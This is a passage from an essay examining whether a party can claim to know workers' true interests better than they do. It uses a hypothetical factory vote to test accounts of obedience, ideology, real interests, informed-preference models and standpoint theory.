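Roberts also finds a flaw in how the puzzle is usually put. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations obey one feeble tyrant, and answered that custom trains them, spectacles distract them, and a small number profit from serving him. Roberts points out that in each of these cases some people give the tyrant power over others. "The people" seem to enslave themselves only when we treat them as a single group. If a factory owner pays 40 foremen double to keep 960 workers in line, the workforce as a whole keeps itself in line, but no individual has chosen her own subjection, and nobody need be under an illusion.

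Several other explanations of obedience do not require false beliefs. The simplest is fear. Workers who expect dismissal or a beating will do as they are told, whatever they think of the owner's right to give orders. Fear alone does not explain why the many are afraid of the few, but Rosen explains this with the case of hostages held by a lone gunman. Every hostage may know that together they could overpower him, but they stay where they are because they have no way to act at the same moment.

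The philosopher Joseph Heath generalised the point in *Ideology, Irrationality, and Collectively Self-Defeating Behavior* (2000). Suppose that a strike by most of the factory would raise everyone's pay by $500 a year, strikers or not, and would cost each striker $300 in lost wages. If all the workers strike, each is $200 better off after a year. But a worker who thinks her own decision has a 1 in 50 chance of tipping the result expects to gain only $10 by joining, and she will lose $300. She goes to work, and so do the others. Each has calculated correctly, though an observer might conclude that they do not know their own interests. Heath argues that critics should look for a problem of this kind before they call anyone irrational. Telling these workers that a strike would benefit them is useless, because they already know it, but a strike fund that covers part of the $300 might help.

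Ideology may still play a part in such cases. Allen Buchanan argues that the two explanations complement each other, and Kogelmann, in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* (2024), finds his argument convincing. This might happen at the factory, where some people will strike at a personal loss if they think they are being wronged, but lose that motive if they believe the owner's terms are fair.

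People may also disagree with their rulers and hide it. The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice village where poor farmers were polite to rich ones in public, but out of sight slandered them, pilfered from them and worked slowly for them. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished a thick theory of false consciousness, in which subordinate people believe the order is just, from a thin one, in which they believe only that it is "natural and inevitable". He thought the thick theory held only under rare conditions. He found the thin one plausible but also rejected it, because serfs, slaves and untouchables have often imagined a world with the ranks reversed or abolished. One might add that resignation is sometimes accurate, since a serf who thought serfdom would outlast him was usually right.

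In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran showed how much it can matter when people conceal their views. Suppose ten workers all privately want a takeover, but differ in how many others must say so before they will. The first will speak regardless, the second needs one person to have spoken already, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaker prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the second worker also needs two, nobody follows the first, and the other nine appear content. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. He also thought that when people conceal their objections for a long time, younger people may never hear them and come to believe sincerely what their parents only pretended to believe.

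These explanations weaken the usual evidence for step one. If people obey because they are afraid, or cannot coordinate, or hide what they think, their obedience is weak evidence of their beliefs, and a leader who cites it as proof of false consciousness has misread them. The remedies also differ, since frightened people need protection and a secret ballot, after which they can speak for themselves. If the factory's vote of 700 to 300 was secret and nobody threatened the voters, fear and concealment explain it poorly, and the party has a better case for examining what the workers believed.

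### Where the false beliefs would come from

Rosen accepts that false consciousness is possible. We all sometimes judge that we were wrong to think or feel as we did, and he sees no reason in principle why one person could not justify a similar judgement about another. But he objects to the further claim that an unjust society produces the false beliefs it needs to survive. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them survive, since natural selection explains how the benefit leads to the trait. Marxists have no comparable account of how a belief's usefulness to capitalism leads workers to hold it. Rosen concludes that there is no good evidence for the claim. He thinks its defenders often argue that because a society is oppressive and its members accept it, they must suffer from false consciousness, which he says does not follow.

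A party can drop the claim about what societies need and still hold that the workers have been misled. But it can no longer infer this from their acceptance of the owner's terms. It has to identify the particular beliefs involved and show what is wrong with them.

The usual reply to Rosen's demand for a mechanism is that the ruling class owns the newspapers and runs the schools and churches. Kogelmann thinks this is incomplete for an economic reason. Suppose rich men own two newspapers and both defend the existing order. If many readers would prefer criticism of it, one owner can take them from the other by printing some. His class would be better off if he refrained, but he would be poorer. So where owners compete, ruling-class opinion can fill every newspaper only if most readers already want it.

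He supports this with studies of propaganda in Germany, Ukraine and the United States, where broadcasts mostly strengthened opinions that people already had. In German districts with a history of anti-Semitism, more access to radio under the Nazis was associated with more anti-Semitic behaviour. In districts without that history, an increase of one standard deviation in radio access was associated with 28% fewer deportations of Jews and 45% fewer letters to a Nazi propaganda paper. In north-eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian television raised the vote for pro-Russian candidates in precincts that already leaned that way, and lowered it where such candidates had won less than 30% at the previous election. When Fox News reached American towns before the 2000 presidential election, support for George W. Bush rose by 2.6% among Republicans and fell by 0.5% among Democrats.

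This is good evidence that people do not believe whatever their rulers broadcast, but weaker evidence that rulers cannot shape opinion. The studies measured how people with settled loyalties responded over a few years. Someone who has heard one view since the age of five, at school, in church and later at work, may have no earlier loyalty with which to resist it. The argument about newspapers also holds only if rivals are free to publish. A government that owns every press and jails its competitors has no such rivals, and several vanguard parties later governed this way.

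Kogelmann's own explanation is that false beliefs can benefit the people who hold them. A woman who gave up her career to raise children may find it painful to think that she was sacrificed for her husband's sake, and believing that women belong at home removes the pain. Other beliefs motivate people. He draws on the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who tried to explain why Americans and Europeans think so differently about getting ahead. About 29% of Americans believe that the poor are trapped in poverty, compared with 60% of Europeans, and about 60% of Americans believe that the poor are lazy, compared with 26% of Europeans. Yet mobility is similar. Between 1984 and 1999, 34% of Americans and 31% of Germans in the middle fifth of incomes moved into the top two fifths. In the economists' model, someone who will get little help if she fails benefits from believing that effort is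 rewarded, because the belief keeps her working. Voters who believe this also vote for small welfare states, which gives the next generation the same reason to believe it.

People cannot choose to believe whatever suits them, but they can avoid evidence against it. Kogelmann cites research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness. Few take the test, and those who don't greatly underestimate their risk and plan their lives like people with no risk. Those who test positive change their plans. So an illusion lasts only if the person holding it can avoid the evidence that would correct it. Kogelmann infers that a slave in the American South, or a woman whom the law barred from voting and owning property, could hardly believe that their society treated everyone equally. The woman might still persuade herself that the roles of men and women were "natural", because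 it is unclear what would count as evidence against that.

His account explains how people could come to hold beliefs that help their rulers without anyone having planned it, though for the most part he argues from plausible cases and does not measure whether the beliefs in fact make oppressed people happier or more successful. If he is right, it has an awkward consequence for the party. He ranks three situations for an oppressed person. The best is to see the truth in a just society, the next is to keep the illusion in an unjust one, and the worst is to see the truth in an unjust one. An agitator who enlightens a small group without bringing down the system has probably moved its members from the second to the last. People who change the channel when he comes on may therefore be looking after themselves reasonably well. (One can deny this by holding that it is better to know the truth even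 when it hurts, as Kogelmann acknowledges.)

### Do the worst-off defend the system most?

Kogelmann writes that he was sceptical about explanations by ideology until he read psychological research on system justification. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed the theory in 1994 that people are motivated to see the social order they live under as fair and necessary, even when it treats them badly. The strongest form of the theory predicts that those who suffer most will defend the order most. Living under arrangements that hurt them creates a mental conflict, which they can reduce by deciding that the arrangements are justified.

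Jost, Pelham and colleagues tested this strong form in *Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System* (2003), using five national surveys in the United States. People with low incomes were more likely than people with high incomes to say that large pay differences are needed to encourage effort. Low-income respondents and African Americans were more willing than others to restrict citizens' and journalists' right to criticise the government. Among Latinos, the poor were more likely than the better-off to trust government officials and to believe the government is run for the benefit of all. These results surprised many readers and looked like direct evidence of false consciousness.

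The pattern did not hold up in larger samples. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), Mark Brandt used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. He compared how much higher- and lower-status groups, defined by income, education and other measures, trusted their government and other institutions. In most comparisons, the groups showed about equal trust or the advantaged showed more. The explanation by mental conflict would suggest that the predicted effect should appear in countries with more inequality or stronger civil liberties, but he found little sign of it there.

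In *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries* (2020), Brandt and colleagues studied 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. The strength of the link varied, but it did not reverse at any level of the eight other factors they examined. The difference between people's perceived status and their income may matter, however. In *Testing the Status-Legitimacy Hypothesis in China* (2020), Li and colleagues found that people with lower income and education justified the system more, while people who felt lower in society justified it less. Perhaps people who are poor but do not feel low in society see less to complain about.

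Jost has replied to his critics that the theory does not depend on the strong form, and that he expects the worst-off to be the system's keenest defenders only under particular conditions. The reply is fair, since many poor people can support a system even if the poor support it less than the rich do. But the retreat matters for vanguard doctrines, because the strong form would have suited them best. It implied that the people with most to gain from a revolution would be the least able to see that, and so would most need others to see it for them. In the larger samples, people at the bottom are if anything somewhat more critical of the system than people at the top.

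Neither side's surveys measure whether respondents are mistaken. A poor respondent who says that pay differences encourage effort may be right, and one who trusts officials may live in a town where they are honest. A researcher would have to establish independently that the system is unjust and that such answers are mistaken before counting them as false consciousness, and the surveys establish neither. They show that people sometimes approve of arrangements under which they do badly, which is the same puzzle Reich raised.

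### Which beliefs can be shown to distort a choice

This research supports the limited claim that some disadvantaged people hold false beliefs which favour those above them, and that some of these beliefs affect what they do. None of it measures how often ideology distorts what people want.

The claim is easiest to establish for definite beliefs about means. A worker may think that the law forbids her to join a union, that the firm made a loss when it made a profit, or that half of all labourers' children become managers. Anyone can look these things up. Even here, it can be unclear which way people are mistaken. Social mobility is similar in Europe and America, but opinions about it differ so much that many people on at least one side of the Atlantic must be wrong. They could as easily be pessimistic Europeans as optimistic Americans. A European who votes for a large welfare state because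 she underestimates mobility is not obviously a victim of the rich.

False consciousness is hardest to establish for the beliefs that theorists of ideology have cared about most, such as that inequality is natural, that owners deserve what they have, or that nothing will ever change. Hardly any evidence counts clearly against these beliefs, so a critic will find it hard to prove them false. By Kogelmann's reasoning, this also makes them the most likely to survive. Beliefs that daily experience plainly contradicts are easier to refute, but Kogelmann's argument suggests that few of the people they harm will hold them.

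The party also has to show that a false belief affected people's choice, since they can hold one without acting on it. Suppose it learns from interviews that 500 of the 700 who accepted the 4 per cent think that only people born to property can manage a plant. Some of the 500 may have voted yes because they have rent to pay. To test whether the belief mattered, the party could bring in workers from worker-run plants, open those plants' accounts to anyone who asks, and hold a second secret ballot that includes a takeover as an option. If 300 people change their votes, the party has good evidence that the belief had been distorting their choice. But those 300 have now corrected the choice themselves, and the party can act with majority support. If only 20 change, the party can still insist that the other 680 are under an illusion that evidence can't dispel, but it would then be relying on what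 it thinks they would want, without any confirmation from their beliefs or votes.

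## True interests and what people would want if they knew more

If 680 workers still prefer the 4 per cent after seeing the evidence, a party that wants to take over the plant has to defend step two by explaining what makes a takeover good for those workers. Philosophers disagree about what a true interest is, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about the factory even when everyone agrees on the facts.

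Suppose everyone agrees that a takeover would cut pay by 10 per cent for five years, after which pay would recover, and would give every worker a vote on how to run the plant. The 700 who accepted the owner's offer include a 61-year-old toolmaker, who will retire in two years on a pension based on her final pay, and a 19-year-old apprentice, who believes that only people from property-owning families can manage a factory.

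### Imputed consciousness

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács gave the best-known Marxist account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg Lukács*, he served as commissar for education in the communist government of 1919 and fled to Vienna when it fell. Westerman (2010), in *The Reification of Consciousness*, reads Lukács's 1923 book, *History and Class Consciousness*, as an attempt to understand why workers in Hungary and Germany had refused to rise in support of revolutionary governments.

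Lukács (1920) argued in *Class Consciousness* that any society contains a limited number of typical positions in production. For each position, he argued, we can infer "the thoughts and feelings which men would have" if they could assess their situation, and the interests arising from it, in relation to society as a whole. This *imputed* class consciousness is "neither the sum nor the average" of what the members of the class think or feel, so a perfect survey of every worker would not reveal it.

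Lukács would impute to the factory's workers a wish to end the system in which they must sell their labour. He would impute it to both the toolmaker and the apprentice, though neither has ever felt it, because they hold the same position in production.

Westerman points out that Lukács himself saw a likeness to the "ideal types" of the sociologist Max Weber. Weber suggested that a historian of the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 should work out what each commander would have done with full knowledge of both armies, and compare this with what he actually did. The method is sensible and can show that a defeat came from poor information, but the historian can use it only because she already knows that both commanders wanted to win.

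With the workers, the aim itself is in dispute. Lukács asks what they would think if they grasped the interests arising from their position, so his definition assumes those interests and cannot be used to identify them. It also leaves open which facts about a person count. The toolmaker is a wage labourer, but she is also about to draw a pension. Lukács considers only her place in production because he accepts Marx's view that this drives history. An economist who rejects that view could use the same method and impute to her a wish for low inflation. What is rational for a class may also not be rational for any of its members, as with the strike that would benefit everyone but that nobody had reason to join.

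Lukács would reply that a theory of society as a whole settles these questions. He thought some classes can see more of society than others from their position. The owners, for example, could never accept the correct explanation of economic crises, even after someone had found it, because they would have to look at society from another class's standpoint and give up their power. If the whole theory is right, the imputation may be right too, but the party then has to defend a theory of history before it can say anything about the 4 per cent. The theory will also be hard to correct. *Gyorgy Lukacs*, a short entry on his thought, recalls his notorious claim that the Marxist method would remain fruitful even if the facts proved Marxism false. The entry answers critics who say he ignored what workers actually think by saying that these critics neglect a "higher reality" beyond empirical facts,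 which a party could also say after losing any vote.

Westerman reports a common complaint that Lukács defined his revolutionary subject so loosely that any group can claim to speak for it. He defends the book's later and more elaborate essay on reification against this complaint, but treats the 1920 definition as a simpler theory that does not address the deeper questions. Lukács publicly retracted the book's views in Moscow in the 1930s, when disagreeing with the party was dangerous, so the retraction is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. In his 1967 preface to a new edition, which is stronger evidence, he conceded that, as he had presented the idea, only a miracle could have turned imputed consciousness into revolutionary action.

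### Kinds of interest

Part of the difficulty is that the word "interest" has several meanings, which *"False Consciousness" and Democracy* (McCoy, 2014) distinguishes. A person has a *stake* in whatever affects her, so residents of Cleveland have a stake in their mayoral election even if they have never heard of it. Something *benefits* her if it is good for her, as calcium is for a child who wants only sweets. It is in her *best interest* if it is still good for her after accounting for any harm to her other interests. Her *subjective* interests are her settled aims, such as becoming a film director. She can hardly be wrong about having such an aim, but she can be wrong about how to achieve it.

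The party can easily show that all 1,000 workers have a stake in a takeover, but showing that they would benefit is harder. McCoy uses the political theorist William Connolly's point that people need a thing in order to do or become something else, and that they usually disagree about that purpose. Workers may need a vote on production to govern themselves at work, but the toolmaker may not care about doing that for her last two years. McCoy also argues that what is good for someone depends partly on the projects she has chosen. A professional cyclist benefits from eating 4,000 calories a day, which would harm most office workers.

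When the party says that the workers voted against their interests, it normally means their best interests. It therefore has to judge whether a say in production would be worth the loss of pay to workers with different plans. Evidence that a takeover would change everyone's life isn't enough, because the party has to show that the change would be an improvement.

### Goods that people need not want

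Gilabert's *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* centers on the distinction between subjectivist and objectivist theories of what is good for people. On a subjectivist theory, something is good for a person only because she wants it or because it helps her get what she wants. Many subjectivists count only the wants she would have if she were well informed. On an objectivist theory, some things are good for her whether or not she wants them. Gilabert argues that critics of ideology should be objectivists.

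Gilabert's main reason comes from how people explain a change of mind. A man who discovers music at 40 may say he came to want it because it was good, and that he had been missing something for years. He thinks music was already good for him before he wanted it. A subjectivist can reply that the man would have wanted music earlier if he had known what it was like, but Gilabert finds this less convincing, because the man cites the value of music to justify his new desire.

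Objectivists still have to say which things are good. Gilabert describes a test from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who asks us to imagine two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of, say, friendship. If the life with more friendship is better for the person living it, and nothing else explains why, friendship belongs on the list of goods. Perfectionists try to unify the list by saying that people's lives go well when they develop and use their capacities. Gilabert prefers to count only valuable capacities, since some features of human nature are useless or harmful.

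On his account, people have interests at work in controlling what they do, developing their talents, cooperating with and caring about others, understanding the world around them, and thinking well of themselves. Following orders all day on a repetitive task serves most of these interests badly. By this standard, the apprentice would probably be better off with the takeover, whatever he thinks about owners.

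The toolmaker's case is less clear. Gilabert also counts subsistence as an interest, and the pay cut would reduce her pension for the rest of her life in return for two years of voting on production. We cannot tell from a list of goods how much of one to give up for another. Gilabert acknowledges this problem, saying he finds it easy to distinguish the concepts of real and apparent interests but not to identify actual examples. Hooker's test also depends on judgement. If the toolmaker compares a life with factory meetings to one without them and prefers the second, the party needs some reason to trust its own judgement over hers.

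### Choosing without the owner's influence

Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, wanted people to decide for themselves what their real interests are. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he noted that some political scientists measured power by who wins open disputes, and that others had added the power to keep a dispute off the agenda. He described a third kind, which shapes people's wants so that no dispute arises. To detect it, he had to compare what people want with what they would have wanted without it. He defined their real interests as what they would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, in particular independently of the power of those who dominate them.

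Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass them until 1962, although the company hardly had to speak against them. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that they would not lose their jobs in exchange for clean air. That proviso matters at the factory, where the workers do lose something in the takeover and there is no equally safe assumption to make.

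Lukes thought that evidence could come from what people do when the powerful have less control over them. He cited the Indian untouchables who, when they had the chance, left Hinduism for religions that promised them equality, which suggests that they had never fully accepted their rank. At the factory, an independent body could guarantee everyone's job and then hold a secret ballot on the takeover. If the apprentice then votes for it, Lukes has good grounds for saying that the takeover was in the apprentice's interest all along.

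Nobody chooses free of all influence. Without the owner's power, the workers would still be influenced by parents, priests and workmates, and now also by the party organising among them. Lukes's condition also rules out the party as the judge of what the workers would have chosen, because the party would gain power from a takeover.

In the second edition (2005), Lukes accepted that people have many conflicting interests and that there is no single correct way to identify the real ones. He still defended the idea of false consciousness, both there and in a 2011 article, *In Defense of "False Consciousness"*. He argued that people who use the phrase need not claim special access to the truth, because they may only mean that the powerful can mislead others. This is a fair defence of step one, but it supports step two much less.

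### Wants that shrink to fit

Someone may also stop wanting a thing because she cannot have it. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences shaped in this way *adaptive preferences*. He named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Gilabert notes that Elster thought people in a subordinate position may lower their aspirations to avoid the frustration of aiming at something that seems out of reach.

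Elster distinguished learning from adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. A woman who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. The fox who dismissed the grapes he couldn't reach as sour would want them again if someone lowered the branch. Critics can therefore test a preference by asking whether it would reverse if the other option became available, without relying on their own view of which option is better.

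In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. The women did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were and did not protest. Nussbaum argued that governments should not treat such acceptance as a measure of what people are owed. She proposed a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health and control over one's environment. She wanted people to remain free not to use them, so someone with enough food may still fast.

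Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepted that some adapted wants are a problem but thought critics identify them too quickly. Adapting is often healthy, as when an injured runner takes up chess. Khader was concerned with wants that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably change if they examined them in better ones. She warned against treating even people with such wants as unable to think for themselves. If only sons will support a woman in old age, she may be doing the best she can by giving them the best food. Khader therefore wanted aid workers to plan changes with the people they hope to help.

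The toolmaker's vote does not look adaptive, because she has a pension to protect and would probably vote the same way even if a takeover were on the ballot. The apprentice may never have let himself want a say in running the plant, because he thought people like him could not have one. If so, what he wants might change once the option became real. But a critic who shows that a want is adaptive has given us a reason to distrust it, and still has to say what the person would want instead.

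### What a fully informed self would want

The philosopher Peter Railton tried to answer that question without a list of objective goods. In two 1986 articles, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, he proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he could see his actual situation with full and vivid knowledge and without errors of reasoning. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so these are good for him even though he does not want them.

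Railton asks what a person's informed self would want *for* the actual one, because the two need different things. A fully informed Lonnie has no use for a medical handbook, but he would want the ignorant Lonnie to have one. Similarly, the toolmaker's informed self, who understands the plant's accounts, might enjoy running it but still advise her actual self, who doesn't understand them, to take the 4 per cent and protect her pension.

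Imagining someone who knows everything relevant to how a whole life should go is much harder than imagining someone who knows one more fact about dehydration. David Sobel raised this problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that reports of what a life is like are not enough, because people cannot fully understand some experiences without having them. But if the informed self has to live through each possible life, some lives become impossible to sample. For example, someone who already knows what other lives offer cannot experience what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, because part of that experience is not knowing.

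The informed self might forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubted that one mind could then compare them fairly. An informed self with far greater powers might see its actual self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and think the actual self better off dead. That judgment would be poor evidence that the person's life is not worth living.

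Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people need the right character, as well as information, to appreciate a life. A cautious person and a reckless one will notice different things about the same year at sea, and nobody can be fully both. If a version of a person has changed enough to appreciate every life, the original person can reasonably ask why that version's preferences should determine what is good for her.

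The order in which people learn things can also affect what they want. Suppose the apprentice spends a year in a worker-run plant that goes bankrupt, then a year in one that thrives. He might become wary of takeovers, whereas someone who saw the thriving plant first might regard the bankruptcy as bad luck. They would have the same information but want different things. A full-information account then gives no single answer unless there is a correct order of learning.

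Defenders can reply that most choices do not need this much knowledge. To choose between the 4 per cent and the takeover, the toolmaker needs to know what each would do to her pension and her working day, but not what it is like to be a monk. We can add facts until further ones no longer change her choice. Defenders can also count something as good for the apprentice only if he would want it whatever order he learned the facts in. This makes the account easier to defend, but leaves it without an answer in just the cases where people disagree.

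They can also treat the informed self's preference only as evidence that something is good, not as what *makes* it good. Gilabert draws this distinction when he discusses Geuss, who suggested that people's real interests are those they would form with perfect knowledge, or in conditions free of coercion and deprivation. Gilabert thinks these tests can support the belief that something is in a person's interest without explaining why it is. If so, Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much weaker, since an imperfect adviser can still give useful evidence. But we then need another theory of what makes something good. Sobel did not conclude that goods are objective, and Gilabert lists him among the recent defenders of subjectivism.

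The replies work best for small, definite choices like Lonnie's, where someone can soon check the advice. Railton thought people often learn their interests by trying something and noticing that they feel better. The party could apply this idea by handing one workshop to its workers for a year and letting other workers visit.

### Estimating how informed people would vote

Political scientists have tried to measure informed preferences with surveys. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) connects this work with the philosophical idea, and quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of interests as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would know after living out each option. Surveys can only approximate these preferences. Researchers ask people what they want, record traits such as age and income, and measure how much they know about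 politics. They then estimate how preferences vary with knowledge among people with similar traits, and predict what everyone would want if they knew as much as the best-informed respondents.

For one trait, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cX + dKX

where p is the probability that a person supports a proposal, K is her knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and X is 1 if she has the trait and 0 if she does not. The last term lets knowledge affect people with the trait differently from people without it. After estimating a, b, c and d from the survey, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves X as it is, and averages the new probabilities. Published models do this with a dozen or more traits at once.

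Suppose that a researcher gives the factory workers a quiz about the firm's accounts and labour law, and that each of them gets either everything right or everything wrong. She finds the following:

| Workers | Quiz result | Number | Accepted the 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or older | All wrong | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| 40 or older | All right | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Under 40 | All wrong | 300 | 180 (60%) |
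| Under 40 | All right | 100 | 40 (40%) |

If X is 1 for workers under 40, the equation fits these figures with a = 1.73, b = −0.89, c = −1.33 and d = 0.08. When K is 1, it gives the older workers a 70% probability of accepting and the younger ones 40%. The estimated informed vote is 600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.4 = 580, which is 120 fewer than the actual 700 but still a majority. The model corrects for the fact that the best-informed workers, 60% of whom accepted, are older than the workforce as a whole, so the researcher has not simply adopted their views.

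In 1996 the political scientist Larry Bartels applied a similar model to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what the model estimated it would be if the voter were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with informed voters. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, Bartels wrote that actual choices fell about halfway between informed votes and a coin flip. He also mentions work by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who took voters' policy positions and party loyalties as given and found that about 70 per cent chose the candidate who best matched their preferences.

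*The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports Althaus's finding that simulated full information shifted collective opinion on policy by an average of 6.5 percentage points per question, and individual probabilities by 12.8. The simulated public was more dovish but more interventionist abroad, less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on moral issues and the limits of government. No party would have welcomed all of these changes. The paper also uses a survey of 2,194 people in the United Kingdom, which included six knowledge questions, to estimate an informed vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%, which would have reversed the result, since Remain lost with 48.1% of the vote.

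These estimates compare different people. If informed people also differ in some way that the survey didn't measure, that difference will appear in the estimates as an effect of information. Suppose that combative workers both study the firm's accounts and vote against its offers. The quiz results would then look the same as they do in the table, even if reading the accounts changed nobody's vote. In that case, 700 would still accept the 4 per cent even if everyone learned everything in the quiz.

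Ahlstrom-Vij answers by including traits that shape political outlook, such as income, religion, party and union membership. He argues that this also preserves what people know from experience, such as what it is like to be poor. But he leaves out authoritarian dispositions, even though they predict political opinions well, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether people develop them. Leaving them out is reasonable if information changes the disposition, but if the disposition comes first and leads people to avoid politics, the omission produces the error that the critics describe.

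Following the same people over time would address this objection better. James Fishkin's deliberative polls do this by asking a representative sample for its views before and after giving it balanced information. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, replies that a few days of reading do not make people well informed, because informed people have also learned ways of thinking about politics that take much longer to acquire. This is plausible, but it suggests that the estimates reflect something broader than knowing more facts.

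The method can estimate the effect of an ideological belief only if informed and uninformed people differ in holding it. If the workers who got everything right in the quiz also think that only people born to property can manage a factory, the model's estimate of what people would want if they were informed will still reflect that belief. Lukács could fairly say that the 58 per cent figure is only an estimate of what informed people under the same illusion would choose, though the researcher could answer that she can at least show where it comes from.

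The philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed governing by such estimates. In his scheme, enlightened preference voting, every citizen may vote, and officials calculate what a public with the same demographic make-up would have wanted if it had passed a test of basic knowledge. He calls this a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij defends a similar scheme but regards it as democratic, because nobody loses the vote. The philosopher David Estlund objects to giving educated people extra votes because they may share biases that come from being richer or whiter than everyone else, and Ahlstrom-Vij wants to avoid this objection.

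The proposal has an advantage over the party's claim because officials could publish the test, the data and the equation for others to check. But someone has to write the test and choose the traits, and either choice could reverse a close result. Citizens could also vote 52 to 48 for one option and receive the other. Even an accurate estimate would not show that officials have the right to override that vote, which is the moral question in step four.

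### Where the answers part

Applied to the two workers, the accounts give the following results:

| Account | The toolmaker, 61 | The apprentice, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed consciousness | A takeover | A takeover |
| Objective goods | Depends on how much her pension counts against a say at work | Probably a takeover |
| Choice without the owner's influence | Whatever she would choose in a protected ballot | Whatever he would choose in a protected ballot |
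| Full information | The 4 per cent | Perhaps a takeover, depending on what he learns first |
| Statistical estimate | 70% likely to accept the 4 per cent | 40% likely to accept the 4 per cent |

The apprentice's case supports part of step two. On several accounts, he could have an interest in a takeover without recognising it, and accepting this doesn't require believing in a hidden will of the working class. But the party needs a claim about the workers as a whole. Suppose half of the 700 who accepted the offer resemble the apprentice and would all prefer a takeover if fully informed, while the other half resemble the toolmaker. Then 350 people misjudged their interests and 350 judged them correctly. The 300 who voted no wanted a larger rise, and some of them might turn down a pay cut too.

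The party could truthfully say that many workers were mistaken, but not that the workers would want a takeover if they knew more. Only Lukács's concept of imputed consciousness guarantees one answer for all workers, and it does so by leaving out the differences in age, pensions and plans that give them different interests.

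## Whether anyone can know another group's interests better

Suppose that 350 of the workers who accepted the 4 per cent would be better off with a takeover but don't realise it. The party still has to explain how it knows this. People often know such things about each other. A safety inspector may know more about the dust in a workshop than the workers who breathe it, because she has measured it, and they can ask to see her readings. In step three of its argument, the party claims to know much more, namely what is good for the workers overall, including how much pay a vote on production is worth.

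### Theory, independence and position

Lenin and Kautsky thought the party's knowledge came from a science of society that few workers had time to study. The party might learn from such a science how worker-run plants fare in a slump. It could then forecast a toolmaker's pension better than she could, but it would not learn from the science how much the pension matters to her.

Party members may also claim to be free of the pressures that mislead the workers. An organiser paid from members' dues can criticise the owner without risking his job, while the apprentice has to please a foreman. But the organiser answers to a committee, and he may lose his job if he reports that the workers were right to accept the 4 per cent offer.

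Lukács thought that some classes can see more of society than others. In a 1923 essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he traced the workers' advantage to their experience of work. An hour of labour appears in the owner's accounts as a quantity with a price, like a ton of coal. The worker sells the hour but also lives through it, and knows it as tiring, dull or skilled. Lukács thought this tension could lead workers to see that society treats them as things, and then that their own activity produces that society and could change it. The owner has no comparable reason to question it.

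Feminists later adapted the argument. In *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), the political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued that women, who did most of the cooking, cleaning and child care, could see how much society depended on this work, while the men who benefited could overlook it. She thought women achieved this standpoint through analysis and political struggle, not simply by being women. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), described Black women servants who saw white families' private lives up close but never belonged to the families, and so had little reason to share their flattering view of themselves.

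These theories are convincing about particular facts. The apprentice knows which machine guards are missing, and the owner may never have looked. But any position can mislead the people in it. In a passage Gilabert quotes, Elster describes how members of a privileged class may assume that what they see from their own position holds for the whole economy. An owner who cuts wages sees his profits rise and concludes that all firms would profit by doing the same, forgetting that other firms' workers buy his goods. Workers can make this mistake too, as when someone who became a foreman through hard work thinks everyone could, though the plant needs only a few. Gilabert also cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who cautions that oppressed people's claims are not always true or justified.

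Standpoint theory has a further drawback for the party because it attributes the knowledge to the people who hold the position. If workers understand more because of their work, the party has a reason to listen to them. Lukács himself came from outside the working class, as the son of a banker whose family had joined the nobility in 1899.

### The party as the bearer of class consciousness

Lukács thought that workers' position meant they could understand society, but that most did not yet. In the essay on organisation in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), he gave the party the task of showing workers what they would think if they understood it. He wrote that the Communist Party had to exist separately so that the proletariat could see its own class consciousness "given historical shape".

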